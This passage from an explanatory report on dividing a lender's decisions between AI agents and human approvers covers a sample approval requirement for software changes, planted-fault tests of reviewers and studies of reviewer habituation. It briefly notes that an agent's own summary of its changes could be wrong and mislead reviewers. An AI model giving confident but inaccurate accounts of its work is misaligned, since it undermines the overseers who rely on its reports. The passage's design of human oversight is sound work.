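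The formula is least suitable for decisions that involve rights. Suppose that, without a loan officer, one refusal in 20 would be wrong, that an officer would correct 60% of the wrong ones, and that each wrongly refused applicant costs the lender $300 in lost profit. The officer would save $9 per refusal, but 20 minutes of the officer's time costs $15. By the formula, the lender should therefore remove the officer, partly because *L* leaves out the applicant's loss. Including that loss would make the calculation fairer, but if the law gives applicants a right to a human decision, the lender can't withdraw it to save money. The panel should use the cost test only after it has made the mandatory allocations.

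### A sample requirement

The panel can now write a requirement for software changes. It sets the threshold at $5,000, below the break-even loss of $7,500, because its estimates could easily be too low.

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Decide whether a software change goes live on a critical system, meaning any system where a fault could cost more than $5,000. The head of engineering keeps the list of these systems. |
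| Approver | The engineer on duty, who must not have requested the change and may review at most 25 changes a day. The head of engineering sets the workload and answers for the arrangement. |
| Information shown | What the change will do to customers and their data, the results taken directly from the test system, related changes from the past week, and how to reverse the change. |
| Time allowed | At least ten minutes for each review, and an answer within four hours. |
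| Default if nobody answers | The change does not go live. After four hours, the request goes to a second engineer. |
| Test of performance | Every three months, the lender plants 50 faulty changes among the real ones. Engineers must stop at least 20 of them and refuse no more than 5% of correct changes. If they fail, the lender stops counting on the approval and halts changes to critical systems until it has fixed the problem. |

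The results come directly from the test system because the agent's own summary could be wrong. In an experiment on approving agents' actions, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the evidence. Adding an explanation of what the evidence showed as a whole was associated with a further reduction, but this result was much less certain. The paper warns that a confident but incorrect summary could mislead reviewers.

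The daily limit protects the engineer's detection rate. At ten minutes each, 25 reviews take just over four hours. Reid and colleagues recommend such a limit and say that when requests exceed it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

The lender has to repeat the test because an engineer who passes in January might not pass in December. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code from AI agents. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, and wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review as they gained experience. They may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code improved, which Yu and colleagues could not measure.

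Fifty planted faults give only a rough estimate. If the engineers stop 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. Even 26% is well above the break-even rate, but the lender still needs a quick way to reverse faulty changes, because the engineers will miss many of them. At 20 real changes a day, about one change in 23 would be faulty during the test instead of one in 200, so the engineers may be more alert than usual. A separate control must keep the planted changes from going live if an engineer approves them.

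The default is to leave the old software in place. Pulliam and colleagues call this kind of default a "dead man" control because it keeps the plant stable if the operator does nothing. It is usually safe, but not if the old software has failed. ONR asks inspectors to check that companies have considered how well an allocation works when a plant moves from normal to abnormal operation. The panel therefore makes an exception that lets the agent reinstall the last approved version without asking during an outage.

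### Choices that rested on judgment

Another competent panel could reach different results. A small lender whose systems write 2,000 log lines a day could have an engineer read them all in about half an hour, so automation would not be mandatory. A panel more worried about stolen data than about angry customers might let the agent block 5,000 accounts at once.

Whether software changes should require approval depends heavily on the estimated loss from a faulty change. If the lender could detect and reverse any faulty change within a minute, the average loss might fall from $50,000 to $500. Approval would then save only $1 per change, and a panel that trusted this estimate would drop the approval requirement and spend the money on better monitoring.

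For loan refusals, the disagreement would be about values. Where the law allows it, another lender might let the agent refuse applicants who clearly fail a published rule, and have its officers spend their time on appeals. Comparing detection rates would not show which arrangement treats applicants better.

The data officer might also object that 100 records are too few to justify erasing 12,000. The chair can overrule this objection but should record it. If the lender later erases the records of a customer who is suing it, the panel's record should show whether anyone warned that the sample was too small, and why the chair went ahead. ONR also tells inspectors to check whether companies have considered how much each allocation criterion should count.
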